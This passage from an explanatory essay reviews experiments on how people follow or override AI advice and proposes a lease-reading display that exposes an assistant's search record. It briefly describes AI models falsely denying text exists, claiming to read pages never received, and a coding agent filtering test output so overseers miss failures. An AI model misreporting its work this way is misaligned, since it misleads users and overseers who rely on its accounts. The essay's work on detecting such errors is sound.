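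The two findings are compatible. A good source helps the minority of readers who open it and may prompt a few others to think harder, but any source can make an answer look well supported. Software could check whether a link works and whether a quotation appears on the page, as the format checker in the DeepMind study did for quotations. That check would catch invented sources, but not real quotations taken out of context.

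Selective quotation is a particular problem with contracts. An assistant could accurately quote a clause on page 12 of a lease that lets the landlord enter "at any reasonable time" and omit the sentence on page 31 that requires 24 hours' notice. Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, especially when documents are longer or more complex than those in their study. Their participants also tended to find evidence with statistics more credible, even though the researchers had removed the names of the sources.

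### Two verdicts from the same model

Some displays break the AI's verdict into parts without adding any evidence. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested such a display in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asking 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw the photographs, technical details, asking price and the AI's overall verdict. Half also saw two separate AI verdicts, one based on the photographs and one based on the technical details.

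The separate verdicts made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. They followed correct advice 74.7% of the time instead of 69.8%, and overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time instead of 41.9%.

The whole effect came from cars on which the two separate verdicts agreed. For those cars, people overrode 25.0% of the AI's errors when they saw the separate verdicts, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the overall verdict. When the separate verdicts disagreed, showing them barely changed the override rate (46.7% against 46.2%). The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both situations. Agreement therefore didn't indicate whether the advice was correct, but people seem to have treated it as confirmation. Both verdicts came from GPT-5.1, so they could easily share a mistake, as AI checkers that read the same incomplete log would.

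Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict implies about reliability. That would avoid the false reassurance, but their participants made no use of the conflicts they saw. It also requires that conflicts predict errors, which has to be established for each system. A separate verdict on the photographs describes how the AI reached its answer but gives a buyer no new information about the car.

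### Judging before seeing the answer

Another approach keeps the verdict but delays it until the person has made a judgment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to rate the probability of guilt in three criminal cases as high, medium or low. The witness statements in each case pointed one way. The verdict from a supposed AI matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

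In that third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. But once the first group had seen the assessment and could confirm or change their answer, 43.2% ended up right, compared with 34.2% of those who had seen the assessment first. That difference was not significant. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. After seeing the AI's assessments, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right on all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others.

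Few people adopted the AI's wrong answer. In the first experiment, 10 of the 74 people who had judged first ended up agreeing with it. Another 32 were right, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". Moving to the middle is roughly what the equal weight view recommends when a peer disagrees, though these participants did not know how reliable the AI was. A tenant can't choose a middle answer about whether a sentence is on the page, but might still drop a complaint after becoming less sure.

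The evidence on judging first is mixed. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on the carbohydrate content of meals, in which people who judged first coped better with wrong AI advice. But the radiologists who saw secretly altered ratings got almost no extra protection from reading the mammogram first. A safer use of a first judgment may be to keep it on record, even if the person who made it has second thoughts. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the AI give a second opinion and having another person settle any disagreement.

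### Displays that explain the AI's confidence

Confidence scores could in principle help people decide which verdicts to check. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this with 56 students who steered a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an automated adviser. Half the students saw the adviser's confidence next to each recommendation. They followed its wrong recommendations 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for those without the scores. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the scores helped.

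This may be because the scores were not very informative. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, although the adviser was wrong on 41% of the hardest problems and none of the easiest. Showing those error rates might have worked better. Confidence scores didn't help the DeepMind raters either, even though that AI's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well.

*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) studied AI-supported fact-checking with 406 participants, including journalists. Explanations made the system seem clearer and more useful, but they did not consistently improve performance and sometimes led to overconfidence. A company that chose between displays based on users' preferences could therefore pick one that makes errors harder to catch.

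### Showing that something is absent

An AI that denies something is in the evidence has no passage to quote, and people who look for evidence and find none may not know what to conclude. One participant in the study by Si and colleagues had to judge the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. The participant found a couple of tours in the passages but nothing about eleven, and judged the claim true.

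To support a denial, a system has to show where it looked. The following interface for the tenant's lease is a proposal, and the studies above did not test it. Instead of answering "no", the assistant would state that it had found no clause about notice before entry in 36 of the 40 pages. Below that, the tenant would see how the assistant had searched:

| Part of the display | What the tenant would see |
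|---|---|
| File | The name of the lease, its date and its length of 40 pages |
| Pages the model received | 1–28 and 33–40 |
| Pages it did not receive | 29–32, which are scans without readable text |
| Phrases searched | "notice", "enter", "access", "inspect" |
| Closest passages | Page 12, on notice to end the tenancy, and page 19, on access for repairs |

Ordinary software would have to fill in these rows from its own records, because a model that can describe an image nobody attached could also report reading pages it never received.

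The missing pages matter. Suppose that nine in ten leases contain a notice clause, that the clause is equally likely to be on any page, and that the search finds it 95% of the time if the model received that page. If the model received only 36 of the 40 pages and the search found nothing, there would still be a 57% chance that the lease contains the clause. If the model had received all 40 pages, the chance would be 31%. A flat "no" would be premature in both cases and probably wrong in the first.

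The tenant also needs a way to point to the disputed passage. At present, the tenant can paste the sentence into the chat, and the model may simply repeat its denial. In the proposed interface, the tenant would highlight the sentence on page 31, and software would look for it in the text that the model had received. There are three likely results:

- The model's copy lacks the sentence. The display says so, and the system sends the model page 31 and asks the question again.
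- The model's copy contains the sentence. The software marks the denial as wrong, and any remaining disagreement is about what the clause means.
- The uploaded file doesn't contain the sentence at all. The tenant is probably reading a different version, such as last year's lease, and the assistant may have been right.

In the first two cases, the tenant would not have to argue with the assistant, because a text comparison would show whether the words are there. The third protects the tenant from rejecting a valid correction. The display should also give the highlighted sentence as much space as the assistant's answer. In Skitka's written scenarios, which described the computer's report and the gauges in equally plain terms, students did not, on average, prefer the computer.

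Experiments give some support to several parts of the proposal. Quotations without verdicts helped inexperienced raters, and people opened documents much more often when they appeared in the same window. But a search record listing 20 phrases and 36 pages looks thorough, and some tenants might trust a wrong denial more because of it, just as people trusted answers with invalid references. The display would also take longer to read than a one-word answer, and some tenants would skip it.

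A fair test would give some people correct denials and others false ones, with either a plain answer or the full display. Researchers would need to count both the false denials people caught and the correct ones they rejected.

The same idea could work for other kinds of shared evidence. The display could show a photograph at the size the model received it, so a user could see that a distant car had shrunk to a few pixels. The user could then draw a box around the car and send that part at full resolution. Vohra and Xu's tests give this step some support, since close-up tiles raised Claude's and Gemini's accuracy. For a test log, software could list every line containing "fail" or "error", along with any filter the coding agent had applied before reading the results. An overseer could read that list in seconds instead of spending six minutes on the log, but would miss a failure that the test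 program had described in other words.
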